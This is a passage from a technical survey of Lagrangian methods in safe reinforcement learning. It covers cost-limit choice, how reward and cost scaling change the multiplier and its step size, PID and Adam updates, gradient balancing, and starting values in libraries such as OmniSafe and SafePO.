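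Different algorithms can also respond to the same change of limit in opposite ways. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano with motor power limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO played more accurately at the two looser limits than at the two stricter ones. CUP, which first improves the policy for reward and then corrects it towards the limit, was least accurate at the loosest limit. This may partly be noise, because each limit was tested with three seeds and 5 million training steps. Neither algorithm got its average cost down to 4.32, the strictest limit.

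A measured curve of return against cost helps to tell whether an algorithm is bad or merely stricter. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested five algorithms in the Point robot's level-1 Goal task, with a limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian and two others had returns of 25.4 to 25.7 but broke the limit, while CPO had a cost of 19 and a return of 2.9. Spoor and colleagues' agents had a return of 6.62 when they trained to a limit of 10, so an agent with a cost of 19 should be able to get a return well above 2.9. The two studies used different training set-ups, but the gap is large enough to suggest that CPO had learned a poor policy, and that its lower cost doesn't fully explain its low return.

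### Recommended limits

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing every Lagrangian method at several limits, at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest the following values:

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| Circle (Point, level 1) | 20 and 150 |
| Goal (Point, level 1) | 15 and 40 |
| Button (Point, level 1) | 50 and 150 |
| Push (Point, level 1) | 10 and 50 |
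| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d | 5 and 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 and 400 |
| Ant | 5 and 400 |

The default limit of 25 is not in the list. Button's lower limit is 50, well away from the region where returns are near zero. Hopper has three limits because its curve has three parts.

These limits are useful for comparing algorithms, but they don't indicate how safe a robot needs to be. A limit of 150 in Circle allows 30% of the steps to be unsafe, which is useful for testing an algorithm on the flat part of the curve but far too loose for a safety requirement. The study ran its three methods at only five of the 17 recommended combinations of task and limit: Push at 10 and the four Velocity tasks at 400. For the other 12, it provides the curves but no comparison of the update rules.

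### Missed limits and divided runs

The fixed multipliers often produced costs that did not match the intended limits. In Circle, the multiplier for a limit of 25 produced a cost of 4.75. In the four Velocity tasks, the costs at the same limit were between 0.5 and 6.3, about a quarter of the limit or less. At a limit of 400, the cost exceeded the limit in three of the four Velocity tasks. Hopper's multiplier for that limit was 0.07, which is lower than any multiplier used to train agents in the sweep.

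Spoor and colleagues attribute the deviations to smoothing. Another cause is likely, because a small change in a fixed multiplier can switch an agent from one behaviour to another, as with the robot that switches between fast and careful driving. The HalfCheetah agents with a fixed multiplier for a limit of 400 fit this pattern. Their average cost was 283.8 with a standard deviation of 427.6, and their average return was 4,089 with a standard deviation of 1,972. The averages and standard deviations would be almost exactly the same if seven of the ten runs had a return of about 2,800 and a cost of 3, and the other three had a return of about 7,100 and a cost of 938.

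If this is what happened, the winning entry for HalfCheetah at 400 averages seven runs that hardly ever broke the speed limit and three that broke it nearly all the time, so it describes no actual agent. The average meets the cost limit, but a designer who trained one agent this way would have a 30% chance of getting one with more than twice the allowed cost. Smoother curves would not fix this, because no fixed multiplier near the switch reliably produces a cost of 400.

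The adaptive rules came much closer to the limit of 25 in the Velocity tasks, with costs from 16.8 to 29.8. At a limit of 400, both adaptive rules had a smaller standard deviation of cost than the fixed multiplier in all four tasks. At 25, the fixed multiplier's cost generally varied less, because its agents rarely broke the speed limit.

Returns also varied widely. The Ant agents trained with a fixed multiplier at a limit of 25 had an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so a few very bad runs may account for the negative average. Spoor and colleagues note that a method that meets the limit on average can still produce individual runs that exceed it, and ask whether practitioners should train to a stricter limit than they need.

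Ten seeds are more than most studies use. Tomilin and colleagues measured how uncertainty shrinks with more seeds, using 20 seeds on each of their level-1 tasks. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. Many of the gaps between methods in the Velocity results are smaller than 30%.

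### One PID setting, one algorithm

The study tested only one setting of the PID update, with the response to the cost's rate of change switched off, so its results provide little evidence of how a well-tuned PID update would perform. *HASARD* found that the PID version of PPO was arguably the most effective method it tested, but that version had only one win in CRAX.

A designer whose code lacks Spoor and colleagues' gradient rescaling can use the measured returns and costs as a guide, but not the multipliers. The rescaling gives reward and cost equal influence at a multiplier of 1, so the multiplier no longer equals the slope of the return-cost curve. In Goal, the fixed multipliers were 4.67 at a limit of 10 and 2.31 at a limit of 25. If these were slopes, the return would rise by 2.31 to 4.67 per unit of cost between the two limits. With the plain gradient update, it rose by only about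 1.1.

Spoor and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the agent for varying its actions. They trained it only in Circle, with 15 fixed multipliers and five seeds. Its curve had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved the better trade-off between return and cost.

That result may not hold for other tasks or better-tuned versions of SAC. Tomilin and colleagues compared Lagrangian versions of the two algorithms. In a task where a humanoid must move forward under a low ceiling, SAC's return was 4,988 and PPO's was 2,719. PPO did better in Goal and in Ant's Velocity task, where SAC's costs were only 5.4 and 0.4, respectively, under a limit of 25. A limit on the flat part of one algorithm's curve may be on the steep part of another's, so the recommended limits are most reliable for PPO.

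## Rescaling rewards by ten: what happens to the multiplier

Changing the units of reward can make a training run very different, even if the task, the algorithm and the cost limit stay fixed. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, but the Lagrange multiplier has to reach a larger value, which takes longer.

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) tested the effect of reward scale on the Point robot's level-1 Goal task, with a cost limit of 25. They trained agents using PPO with an adjustable multiplier, and multiplied all rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10. In every run, the multiplier started at zero and followed the same update rule and settings. The three runs learned very differently. Their multipliers differed by roughly a factor of ten from one reward scale to the next, and the multiplier for the largest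 rewards had not reached its full value when training ended. In his thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) also points to the large variation in cost between these runs. When Stooke and colleagues added a correction that balances the influence of reward and cost, learning was nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales.

### How the multiplier and step size scale

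If every reward is multiplied by ρ, the Lagrangian becomes ρJ_R − λ(J_C − d). Multiplying λ by ρ as well scales the whole expression by ρ, so the same policies maximise it and the optimal multiplier λ* is ρ times larger. The violation J_C − d doesn't depend on reward, so the plain gradient update still adds the same amount per step, but λ must change by ρ times as much. Reproducing the original run requires multiplying both the initial λ and the step size η by ρ.

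In the three-behaviour example, multiplying rewards by ten gives returns of 100 for fast driving, 60 for careful driving and 0 for standing still. The robot now switches from fast to careful driving at λ = (100 − 60)/(50 − 10) = 1 instead of 0.1, and from careful driving to standing still at λ = 60/(10 − 5) = 12 instead of 1.2. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.001, each round of fast driving adds 0.025 to λ. Starting from zero, λ now takes 40 updates to reach the first switch instead of four, and the robot drives at twice the cost limit throughout. Raising the step size to 0.01 brings the number of updates back to four.

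Stooke and colleagues observed the same equivalence in training. When they made rewards ten times larger without correcting for it, the agent learned as if they had divided the multiplier's settings by ten. In further runs with the plain gradient update, they multiplied the original rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 and used step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 respectively. The agent learned the same way in all three cases.

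If costs and the limit are both multiplied by c, the step size for λ must be divided by c², unlike when rewards are rescaled. The penalty term becomes λc(J_C − d), so λ must be c times smaller to have the same effect. But the violation is c times larger, so each plain gradient step on λ grows by a factor of c when it should shrink by that factor.

In the example with c = 10, the costs are 500, 100 and 50 and the limit is 250. The switches are at λ = 4/400 = 0.01 and λ = 6/50 = 0.12. At the old step size of 0.001, one round of fast driving raises λ from 0 to 0.25, past both switches, and the robot stands still. It then goes through the same wasteful three-round cycle as with a step size of 0.1 in the original units. Dividing the step size by 100 restores the original behaviour.

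Multiplying the costs by c without changing the limit d changes the problem, because cJ_C ≤ d is equivalent to J_C ≤ d/c. With a limit of 25, multiplying the costs by ten is the same as lowering the limit to 2.5, which is infeasible because the robot incurs a cost of 5 even when standing still. Dividing the costs by ten is the same as raising the limit to 250, which lets the robot drive fast all the time.

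| Change | λ* | Step size that reproduces the original run |
|---|---|---|
| None (limit 25) | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Rewards × 10 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Costs and limit × 10 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Rewards, costs and limit × 10 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Costs × 10, limit still 25 | None (infeasible) | None |

A designer can easily make such a rescaling by accident. Stating cost as a rate per step instead of a sum over 1,000 steps, while leaving the return as a sum, sets c to 0.001. The limit of 25 becomes 0.025, λ* becomes 1,000 times larger, and the step size must be a million times larger to compensate.

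A cap on the multiplier has units too. With the original rewards and a cost limit of 8, λ* is 1.2, and a cap of 10 does no harm. With tenfold rewards, λ* is 12, but the cap holds λ at 10. At that value, careful driving is the robot's best policy, and its cost stays at 10, above the limit, however long the robot trains.

### The PID update

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a controller that engineers use in everything from thermostats to aircraft. Stooke and colleagues treat the episode cost as the quantity to control and the multiplier as the control signal. After each batch of episodes, their rule computes

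λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current violation J_C − d. The term I sums all violations so far and never falls below zero. The term ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost has fallen. The designer chooses the constant gains K_P, K_I and K_D.

With K_P and K_D at zero, the rule is the plain gradient update with step size K_I. Its weakness is a lag. The sum I keeps growing as long as there is any violation, so λ peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit and then pushes the cost well below it. The proportional term reacts to the violation at that moment. In the following illustration the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01 and the sum starts at zero:

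| Episode cost | Violation | Sum I | λ with K_P = 0 | λ with K_P = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 10 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | −10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

With the proportional term, the penalty is strongest at the start and begins to fall before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero when the cost equals the limit, and some penalty is usually needed to keep the cost there. After a long violation, the integral term can be large and slow to fall, a problem called windup.

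The derivative term can act before any violation occurs. If cost rises from 15 to 24, the violation is still negative, but ∂ is 9 and pushes λ up. When cost falls, ∂ is zero, so it never impedes an improvement. Batch-to-batch noise would make this term erratic, so Stooke and colleagues smooth it and compare costs 15 updates apart.

In experiments that varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, adding a proportional term reduced the total violation over training in all four Safety Gym tasks wherever K_I was below 0.1. Raising K_I instead also suppressed the swings in cost, but λ then jumped between extremes and the agents earned less reward. Because the proportional term widens the range of workable gains, it gives some protection against an unknown reward scale, since larger rewards have the same effect as smaller gains.

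The same scaling rules apply to all three gains. They must be multiplied by ρ when the rewards are, and divided by c² when costs and the limit are multiplied by c, because Δ, I and ∂ also become c times larger. The training settings of Stooke and colleagues include a cost scaling of 1/10, so copying the gains alone doesn't reproduce their set-up. Omitting that factor would make the penalty respond 10 times as strongly if it applied only to the cost in the policy's objective, and 100 times as strongly if it also applied to the measured violation.

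### Dividing the objective by 1 + λ

A large multiplier can also destabilise learning by making the policy's updates very large. Each update follows the gradient of J_R − λJ_C, so if the gradients of return and cost both have length 1 and λ is 100, the combined gradient can be as long as 101.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ. This gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At λ = 1 each weight is one half, and at λ = 99 reward has weight 0.01 and cost 0.99. The combined gradient is never longer than the longer of the reward and cost gradients. For a fixed λ, the division doesn't change which policy is best, because 1 + λ is positive.

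Dividing by 1 + λ does not change the relative scale of reward and cost, because it multiplies both gradients by the same number. It also slightly disturbs the first scaling rule. If rewards and λ are both ten times larger, the gradient is ten times longer before division. After division, it is 5.5 times longer when the original λ is 0.1, and the factor approaches 1 as λ grows. An optimiser such as Adam, which adapts its steps to the size of recent gradients, would cancel most of this difference.

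### Balancing the gradients

The correction in the reward-scale experiment multiplies the cost gradient by a ratio

β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

where the bars stand for the length of a gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the policy follows (1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C. At λ = 1, reward and cost contribute equally long gradients whatever their units. Multiplying rewards by ten makes ∇J_R and β both ten times larger, so the update keeps its direction at the same λ. The gains don't need to change.

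The correction removes only part of the effect of cost scale. If costs and the limit are c times larger, β is c times smaller and the balance between the gradients is unchanged. But the controller still receives a violation c times larger, so its gains have to be c times smaller to compensate. Dividing the violation by the limit would remove this factor, but that doesn't work when the limit is zero. Stooke and colleagues rescaled only the rewards, so their experiment doesn't test this case.

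A constant factor on reward is also the easiest test for this method, because β cancels it by construction. The result is still informative because the networks that estimate future reward and cost shared parameters with the policy, so larger rewards could have disturbed learning through those parameters. Evidently they disturbed it very little. Stooke and colleagues also got roughly the same learning at all three reward scales with Doggo in the level-2 Goal task with a limit of 50. They argue, plausibly, that the correction should help one set of gains work across different tasks and throughout a run in which the balance between reward and cost shifts, but rescaling the rewards of a single task doesn't show this.

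They also tried a ratio based on how much the action probabilities would change after an update for reward alone and after one for cost alone. It worked, but its results were less uniform. One possible reason is that this measure of change (the KL divergence) grows, for small steps, with the square of the step size. With plain gradient steps, multiplying rewards by ten would then multiply the ratio by 100 instead of 10.

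With this correction, the slope of the return-cost curve corresponds to λβ instead of λ. At an optimal policy where the limit binds, ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C, so β equals λ* and the rescaled multiplier is 1. Stooke and colleagues therefore call 1 an obvious starting value, although they started at 0 in the experiment.

It also means that gradient balancing works poorly with fixed multipliers. With exact gradients, any fixed multiplier above 1 makes the cost gradient longer than the return gradient, so every small step lowers cost until one of the gradients vanishes. A fixed multiplier below 1 likewise makes every small step raise return. Training could therefore settle at a trade-off between the two only with a multiplier of 1. Spoor and colleagues balance the gradients in their code, yet they measured a range of costs at fixed multipliers above 1. Noise in the estimated gradients probably explains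 much of this, because it changes their lengths and therefore β.

### Weak and noisy gradients

Noise makes an estimated gradient longer on average. Suppose the true cost gradient has length 1 and the noise, in unrelated directions, has a typical length of 3. The estimate's length is then about √10 ≈ 3.2. If the reward gradient is accurate, β is less than a third of its proper value, and cost has too little influence at any given λ. The controller can compensate by raising λ, but reward and cost no longer have equal influence at λ = 1.

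A cost gradient close to zero causes a different problem. If its length is 0.001 and the reward gradient's length is 1, β is 1,000. Multiplying by β stretches the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, even if the cost gradient is mostly noise. If an agent incurs no cost in a batch, its estimated cost gradient can be exactly zero, which leaves β undefined. The multiplier limits the damage, because an agent with little cost is usually below its limit and λ is falling. But while λ is still high from an earlier violation, the amplified noise strongly affects the update.

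Stooke and colleagues smooth β by keeping 90% of the old value at each update, which evens out noise but adds a delay. Suppose β has settled at 1,000 and the cost gradient suddenly grows to length 1, as when a robot first meets an obstacle. After one update, β is still about 900, so at λ = 1 the cost gradient has about 900 times the influence of the reward gradient. β takes 66 updates to fall below 2. PPO's limits on policy changes would reduce the effect, but for a while the agent would learn almost nothing about its task.

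A weak reward gradient is worse for safety because β is then close to zero, and the correction shrinks the cost gradient along with the reward gradient. An agent that has found no reward yet, which is common when rewards are sparse, would also learn very little about avoiding cost. An optimiser that enlarges small gradients would partly offset this.

Setting a minimum value for the denominator prevents division by a near-zero cost gradient, but a fixed minimum can make β depend on the cost units again. A floor of 0.01 on the cost gradient's length might never apply in a task, but might always apply after someone divides the costs by 100. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, solve a similar problem with a floor that scales with the data. They compare several runs of a simulated hybrid vehicle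 and divide differences in return by their standard deviation, which can approach zero as the runs become alike. Their denominator never falls below a set fraction of the average size of the returns, plus a small constant. The same approach would suit β, with a floor based on the typical length of recent cost gradients.

Neither correction can make an infeasible limit feasible, because they change the policy's updates but not the limit or the cost of a given policy. In the three-behaviour example with a limit of 4, the lowest possible cost is 5, so the violation is always at least 1. The plain gradient update therefore adds at least η to the multiplier every time, with or without the corrections. Multiplying the cost and the limit by the same positive factor c doesn't help either, since the lowest possible cost, 5c, still exceeds the limit, 4c.

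### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) contains the most direct recent test of what happens when reward and cost have different scales. It builds on GRPO, a method for training language models and other large models. For each prompt or starting state, GRPO samples a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result measures how much better or worse each attempt was than the others.

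A designer who adds a Lagrange multiplier can standardise reward and cost after combining them or before. Girgis and colleagues prove that combining them first changes the multipliers. A cost with weight λ gets an effective weight of λσ_C/σ_S, where σ_C is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and σ_S is that of the combined score. Suppose reward and cost each have a weight of 0.5 and vary independently, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. The combined score has a standard deviation of about 5, so the effective weights are about 1 for reward and 0.05 for cost. Multiplying rewards by ten would cut the effective weight of cost to about 0.005. Standardising reward and cost before combining them keeps both weights at 0.5, with or without the rescaling.

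One experiment compared the two orders in a small grid world with lava tiles and a battery, where both kinds of violation had a limit of 1%. Combining before standardising gave cost too much influence, so violations fell almost to zero early on and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Standardising first let the violation rates rise towards their limits, as the designer had intended.

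On a driving benchmark, the distortion went the other way. The agents had to satisfy each of three safety rules in 99% of cases. With the combined score, the multiplier for the rule about staying on the drivable area was close to its maximum, but the rule was still not met. In real scenes, standardising first gave 92.8% compliance with that rule and an overall driving score of 0.774, compared with 88.7% and 0.743 for combining first. In harder, synthetic scenes, the overall scores were 0.516 for standardising first and 0.436 for combining first. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.737 in the real scenes and 0.536 in the synthetic ones, where it did best of the three methods.

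They also trained language models to give short answers to school mathematics problems, with correctness as one of the constraints. When they standardised first, the share of correct answers rose at all three model sizes, and it rose most for the largest model, from 73.1% to 88.7%. PPO-Lagrangian reached 89.1% with the largest model but did worse with the two smaller ones.

These experiments vary the order of two operations without changing the rewards, so they show that scale matters but not how sensitive each method is to it. Separate standardisation has the same weak point as the gradient ratio, because the standard deviation of the cost is zero if no attempt in a group breaks a rule. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method for training robot control models safely, uses the same separate standardisation before applying its multiplier.

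*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) considers the scale of costs but not of rewards. It notes that larger costs make the multiplier grow faster, as a larger step size does, and reports that PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to the step size. Its method replaces the cost penalty with a safety term that always lies between −1 and 0, so the units of cost no longer matter, but multiplying the rewards by ten still reduces the term's influence.

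Newer update rules don't necessarily escape the problem. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do without a step size for the multiplier. For each batch of episodes, they choose the λ between 0 and a cap that minimises

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − J_C) + λ²/(2κ)

R and C are an episode's total reward and cost, and E is the average over the batch. The first term gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return, and the last term keeps λ from reacting too strongly. The paper sets τ to 1, κ (which it calls β) to 0.1 and the cap to 10 on two sets of tasks with very different rewards.

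When rewards are multiplied by ρ, the formula multiplies λ by ρ only if τ, κ and the cap are also multiplied by ρ. When costs and the limit are multiplied by c, κ has to be divided by c², like a step size. Yu and colleagues tried values of κ from 0.1 upwards and found that costs stayed below the limit of 25 and returns stayed between 3,086 and 3,200. They also varied τ from 1 to 2. Multiplying only the rewards by ten would be equivalent to dividing τ, κ and the cap by ten, which is outside the range they tried.

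Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, extend the PID update with a controller that estimates disturbances from recent costs and guides the cost smoothly down to the limit. They keep the division by 1 + λ. In a task where a simulated racing car drives to a goal, they varied two gains separately, each over a hundredfold range. With PPO, cutting one gain from 1 to 0.01 lowered the share of training spent over the limit from 70% to 20%, compared with 79% for PID and 84% for the plain gradient update. All the settings beat both older rules, but the 50-point spread shows that performance still depends heavily on this gain. A change in reward scale would also act on all the gains at once.

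The gradient ratio has not become standard in software. OmniSafe's PID multiplier has settings for the three gains, smoothing, a cap, the starting value and two kinds of normalisation, but none for the ratio of gradient lengths. Anyone who reuses its gains on a task with larger rewards has to rescale them by hand.

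## Starting values of the multiplier in published code

Every run needs a value of the multiplier to begin with. Published starting values include 0, 0.001 and 1.

| Code or study | Starting multiplier | Update rule | Step size or gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Gym agents (2019 code) | 1 | Adam | 0.05 |
| SafePO (current documentation) | 0.001 | Adam | 0.035 |
| OmniSafe (2023 source code) | User's choice | Any PyTorch optimiser | User's choice |
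| FSRL | None needed | PID | 0.05, 0.0005, 0.1 |
| Stooke and colleagues | 0 | Plain gradient and PID | Varied |
| Spoor and colleagues | 1 | OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian | 0.035 |

OmniSafe's multiplier code takes the starting value, step size and optimiser name from the user's settings and has no default numbers of its own. Its development version raises any starting value below 0.00001 to 0.00001, which makes no practical difference at these step sizes. FSRL needs no starting value because its PID rule computes the multiplier from the measured costs at every update.

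### A plain gradient step and an Adam step

Comments in OmniSafe's code give the formula for the plain gradient update, but the code passes the violation to whichever optimiser the user names. SafePO uses Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size.

SafePO's documentation includes an example with an episode cost of 50 and a limit of 25. With a step size of 0.035, a plain gradient update would add 0.035 × 25 = 0.875 to the multiplier, taking it from 0.001 to 0.876. Adam instead multiplies the step size by the ratio of the average gradient to the gradient's typical size. Both are 25 on the first update, so the multiplier rises by 0.035, to 0.036. At that rate, Adam needs 25 updates to raise the multiplier as much as one plain gradient update.

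The first Adam step is 0.035 whether the violation is 1 or 500, but later steps also depend on earlier violations. If an agent is 250 over the limit for ten updates and then 5 over for the next ninety, the step under PyTorch's standard settings has shrunk to about 0.002 by the end, because Adam's running average of squared gradients still includes the large early violations.

Adam also reacts late when the violation changes sign. If an agent's cost is 25 over the limit for ten updates and then drops to zero, the multiplier rises for four more updates before it starts to fall. The plain gradient update would lower it immediately.

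The size of Adam's updates depends little on the size of the violation, which changes one of the scaling rules. If the costs and the limit are both c times larger, Adam's step size has to be c times smaller, rather than c² times smaller as with the plain gradient.

Spoor and colleagues describe their multiplier update as gradient ascent, but they ran it in OmniSafe and probably used Adam. An unconstrained HalfCheetah agent breaks the speed limit in about 920 steps per episode. For this agent, with a cost limit of 25, a single plain gradient update with their step size would raise the multiplier by 31.

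OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian updates the multiplier before the policy, so the policy usually doesn't train with the starting value. In the example above, the first policy update would use a multiplier of 0.036 with Adam or 0.876 with the plain gradient.

### What a multiplier of 1 means

In the three-behaviour example, a robot with a multiplier of 1 chooses to drive carefully. If the multiplier stays at 1, dividing all rewards by ten makes the robot choose to stand still, and multiplying the original rewards by 100 makes it choose to drive fast. A starting value of 1 can therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on the units.

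Some code changes these units during training. PPO and TRPO learn from advantages, which estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. Programs often standardise advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. OpenAI's Safety Gym code does this for reward but only subtracts the mean for cost. If the reward advantages have a standard deviation of σ_R, a multiplier of λ has the effect of λσ_R in the original units. The balance between reward and cost therefore no longer depends on the scale of the rewards, but it still depends on the scale of the costs.

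If a program fully standardises both the reward and cost advantages, the effective multiplier is λσ_R/σ_C, where σ_R and σ_C are their respective standard deviations. When σ_R is 0.5 and λ is 1, a fall in σ_C from 1 to 0.1 raises the effective multiplier from 0.5 to 5. An agent that learns to avoid most costs may therefore face a heavier penalty on each remaining unit of cost, even though the logged multiplier hasn't changed.

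Anyone who copies a starting value from published code also needs to copy its normalisation settings, which differ between libraries. OmniSafe's documentation lists separate switches for standardising reward and cost advantages, while FSRL has a single advantage setting, which is on by default. The environment in SafePO's sample code normalises observations but not rewards or costs. In SafePO's tests, normalising observations consistently helped, while normalising rewards sometimes hurt, especially in the Hopper and Walker2d Velocity tasks.

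SafePO and OmniSafe both divide the combined advantage by 1 + λ, so a starting multiplier of 0.001 gives the cost advantage only about 0.1% of the total weight.

Spoor and colleagues started the multiplier at 1 with gradient balancing, for which 1 is a natural choice. But this was about 14 times their fixed multiplier for Hopper at a cost limit of 400, and about a fifth of their fixed multiplier for Goal at a cost limit of 10.

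### Starting low

With a multiplier near zero, an agent first learns the task almost as if it had no constraint, so it learns where the reward is but also breaks the limit. At SafePO's settings, Adam needs at least 29 updates to raise the multiplier from 0.001 to 1. With 20,000 steps per update, as in OmniSafe's sample code, 29 updates take 580,000 steps, or about 6% of a 10-million-step run. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a real robot could do a lot of damage in that time.

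A low multiplier step size prolongs the early phase of light penalties. Carleton College's *video rendering* page describes a student project that trained a simulated car with PPO-Lagrangian and a reduced multiplier step size. The students call the early phase a "training period" because the car received little penalty for its first risky drives. They count the run among their best for safety, although the car left the map near the end. This evidence is anecdotal, covers one setting, and concerns the step size rather than the starting value.

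### Starting high

An untrained robot bumps into things long before it reaches a goal. If the multiplier starts high, the robot may improve its penalised return fastest by not moving. The multiplier then falls, but by then the policy may assign very little probability to the movements that lead to reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, likewise warn that excessive punishment can make an agent too conservative to explore.

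The update rule determines how long a high starting multiplier takes to fall. Suppose the multiplier starts at 10 and the robot stands still and incurs no cost. With a cost limit of 25 and a step size of 0.035, the plain gradient update lowers the multiplier by 0.875 per update, so it reaches zero in 12 updates. Adam takes about 286 updates, more than half of a 500-update run.

Under the plain gradient update, a high starting multiplier also takes longer to fall when the limit is strict. Costs can't be negative, so the agent can be at most d under the limit, and the multiplier can fall by at most ηd per update. At a limit of 5, the fall from 10 to zero takes 58 updates instead of 12. At a limit of 0, the agent can never be under the limit, so neither rule can lower the multiplier, and a starting value that is too high stays too high for the whole run. This matters for comparisons that set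 the limit to 0 for every method, as *SB-TRPO* did.

The starting value can also affect the multiplier for a long time under the PID update if the code stores it in the accumulated sum. Spoor and colleagues started their PID runs with a multiplier of 1 and gains of 0.0001. At a cost limit of 10, the multiplier would take about 1,000 of the 1,750 updates to fall to zero, even if the agent incurred no cost.

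Slow updates are also a problem when the multiplier starts too low. In Goal, the PID agents ended 17.5 over the limit of 10. A steady violation of that size would raise the multiplier by about 3.1 over the whole run, but the fixed multiplier for this limit was 3.7 above the starting value. Larger violations early in training would have raised the multiplier faster, but it may still have been too low for most of the run, which would help explain why these agents missed the limit so clearly.

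### Advice and evidence

OmniSafe's documentation warns that a high starting value or step size may lead to low reward, and that with lower settings the agent may break the constraint. It reports no experiment that varies either setting. OmniSafe's *Case Study* attributes the large swings in PPO-Lagrangian's cost to the difficulty of choosing starting values and learning rates, but its experiments, on four tasks with five seeds and 10 million steps each, compare algorithms, not starting values.

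Good evidence supports the part of this advice about step sizes. In experiments by Stooke and colleagues, very large step sizes suppressed the swings in cost but also lowered returns. Their algorithm started the accumulated sum at zero, so different starting values cannot explain this pattern.

None of the studies or libraries in the table reports an experiment that changes only the starting value. The effects of a low or high start described above are plausible, but these sources don't show how large they are.

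The Velocity results of Spoor and colleagues are weak evidence that a high starting value can do lasting harm. At a limit of 400, agents with a fixed multiplier had a higher average return than agents with either adaptive rule in all four tasks. The multiplier in the adaptive runs started at 1, which was much too high for at least Hopper. Some adaptive agents may have learned early to run slowly and never found a faster gait. But the fixed-multiplier agents exceeded the limit in three of the four tasks, which also helps to explain their higher returns. Repeating the adaptive runs from 0.01 or 0.1 would show how much the starting value contributed.

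Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give evidence that the right policy learning rate depends on the multiplier. They trained PPO-Lagrangian agents on a simulated car task with a cost limit of 10, the multiplier fixed at 1 or 5, and five runs per setting. At a multiplier of 1, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003, which left the agent over the cost limit. At a multiplier of 5, the lower rate worked better. An experiment that compares starting values at only one policy learning rate could therefore favour those that suit that rate, for reasons unrelated to exploration.

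Chen and colleagues propose lowering the policy learning rate as the multiplier rises. If the reward and cost gradients change at the same rate when the policy changes, one of their two formulas is equivalent, for plain gradient steps, to dividing the objective by 1 + λ. SafePO and OmniSafe already do something very similar.

### Whether training erases the start

In theory, the influence of the starting value fades. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the best multiplier found in K plain gradient updates can be from optimal, measured by the value of the Lagrangian after maximising over policies. The starting value λ₀ appears in only one term:

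(λ₀ − λ*)² / (2ηK)

In the three-behaviour example at a limit of 25, λ* is 0.1. With a step size of 0.001 and 500 updates, this term is 0.81 if the multiplier starts at 1 and 0.01 if it starts at 0.001. With 5,000 updates, both values would be a tenth as large.

The bound has two more terms, and more training does not necessarily shrink either of them. One grows with the step size. The other is the average policy error, meaning how far the policy falls short of the best one for the current multiplier. Suppose a high starting multiplier has taught the robot to stand still, and it no longer tries anything else. Once the multiplier falls to zero, fast driving would earn 10 and standing still earns 0, so the policy error is 10 at every update. That is more than the highest return available within the limit, 7.5, so the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees anything useful.

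Chen and colleagues also bound the policy error itself, but this bound assumes that the Lagrangian is strongly convex in the policy's parameters. They minimise the negative of the usual objective, so the assumption means that the Lagrangian has a single lowest point and no other place where gradient descent could get stuck. They acknowledge that this is generally false in reinforcement learning. The theorem also covers only the plain gradient update, not Adam.

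Stooke and colleagues point out that the multiplier can move away from λ* even if it starts there, because the policy is only partly trained at each update. For example, an untrained robot that collides often enough to exceed the cost limit will push the multiplier up.

A designer can recognise a stuck policy from the training log. If the multiplier has been at zero for many updates and the agent still earns almost no reward, the penalty is no longer holding the agent back. More training from the same policy may not help, but a new run with a lower starting multiplier might.

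## An impossible constraint in a video-game task: the multiplier grows without bound

A multiplier that starts too high can still fall once the agent's cost drops below the limit. If the limit is infeasible, the cost never drops below it, and the multiplier rises for as long as training lasts. Roy, Girgis and colleagues deliberately created this situation in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They did the work at Ubisoft, a video-game company, and wanted to train computer-controlled characters without hand-tuning a reward for every rule.

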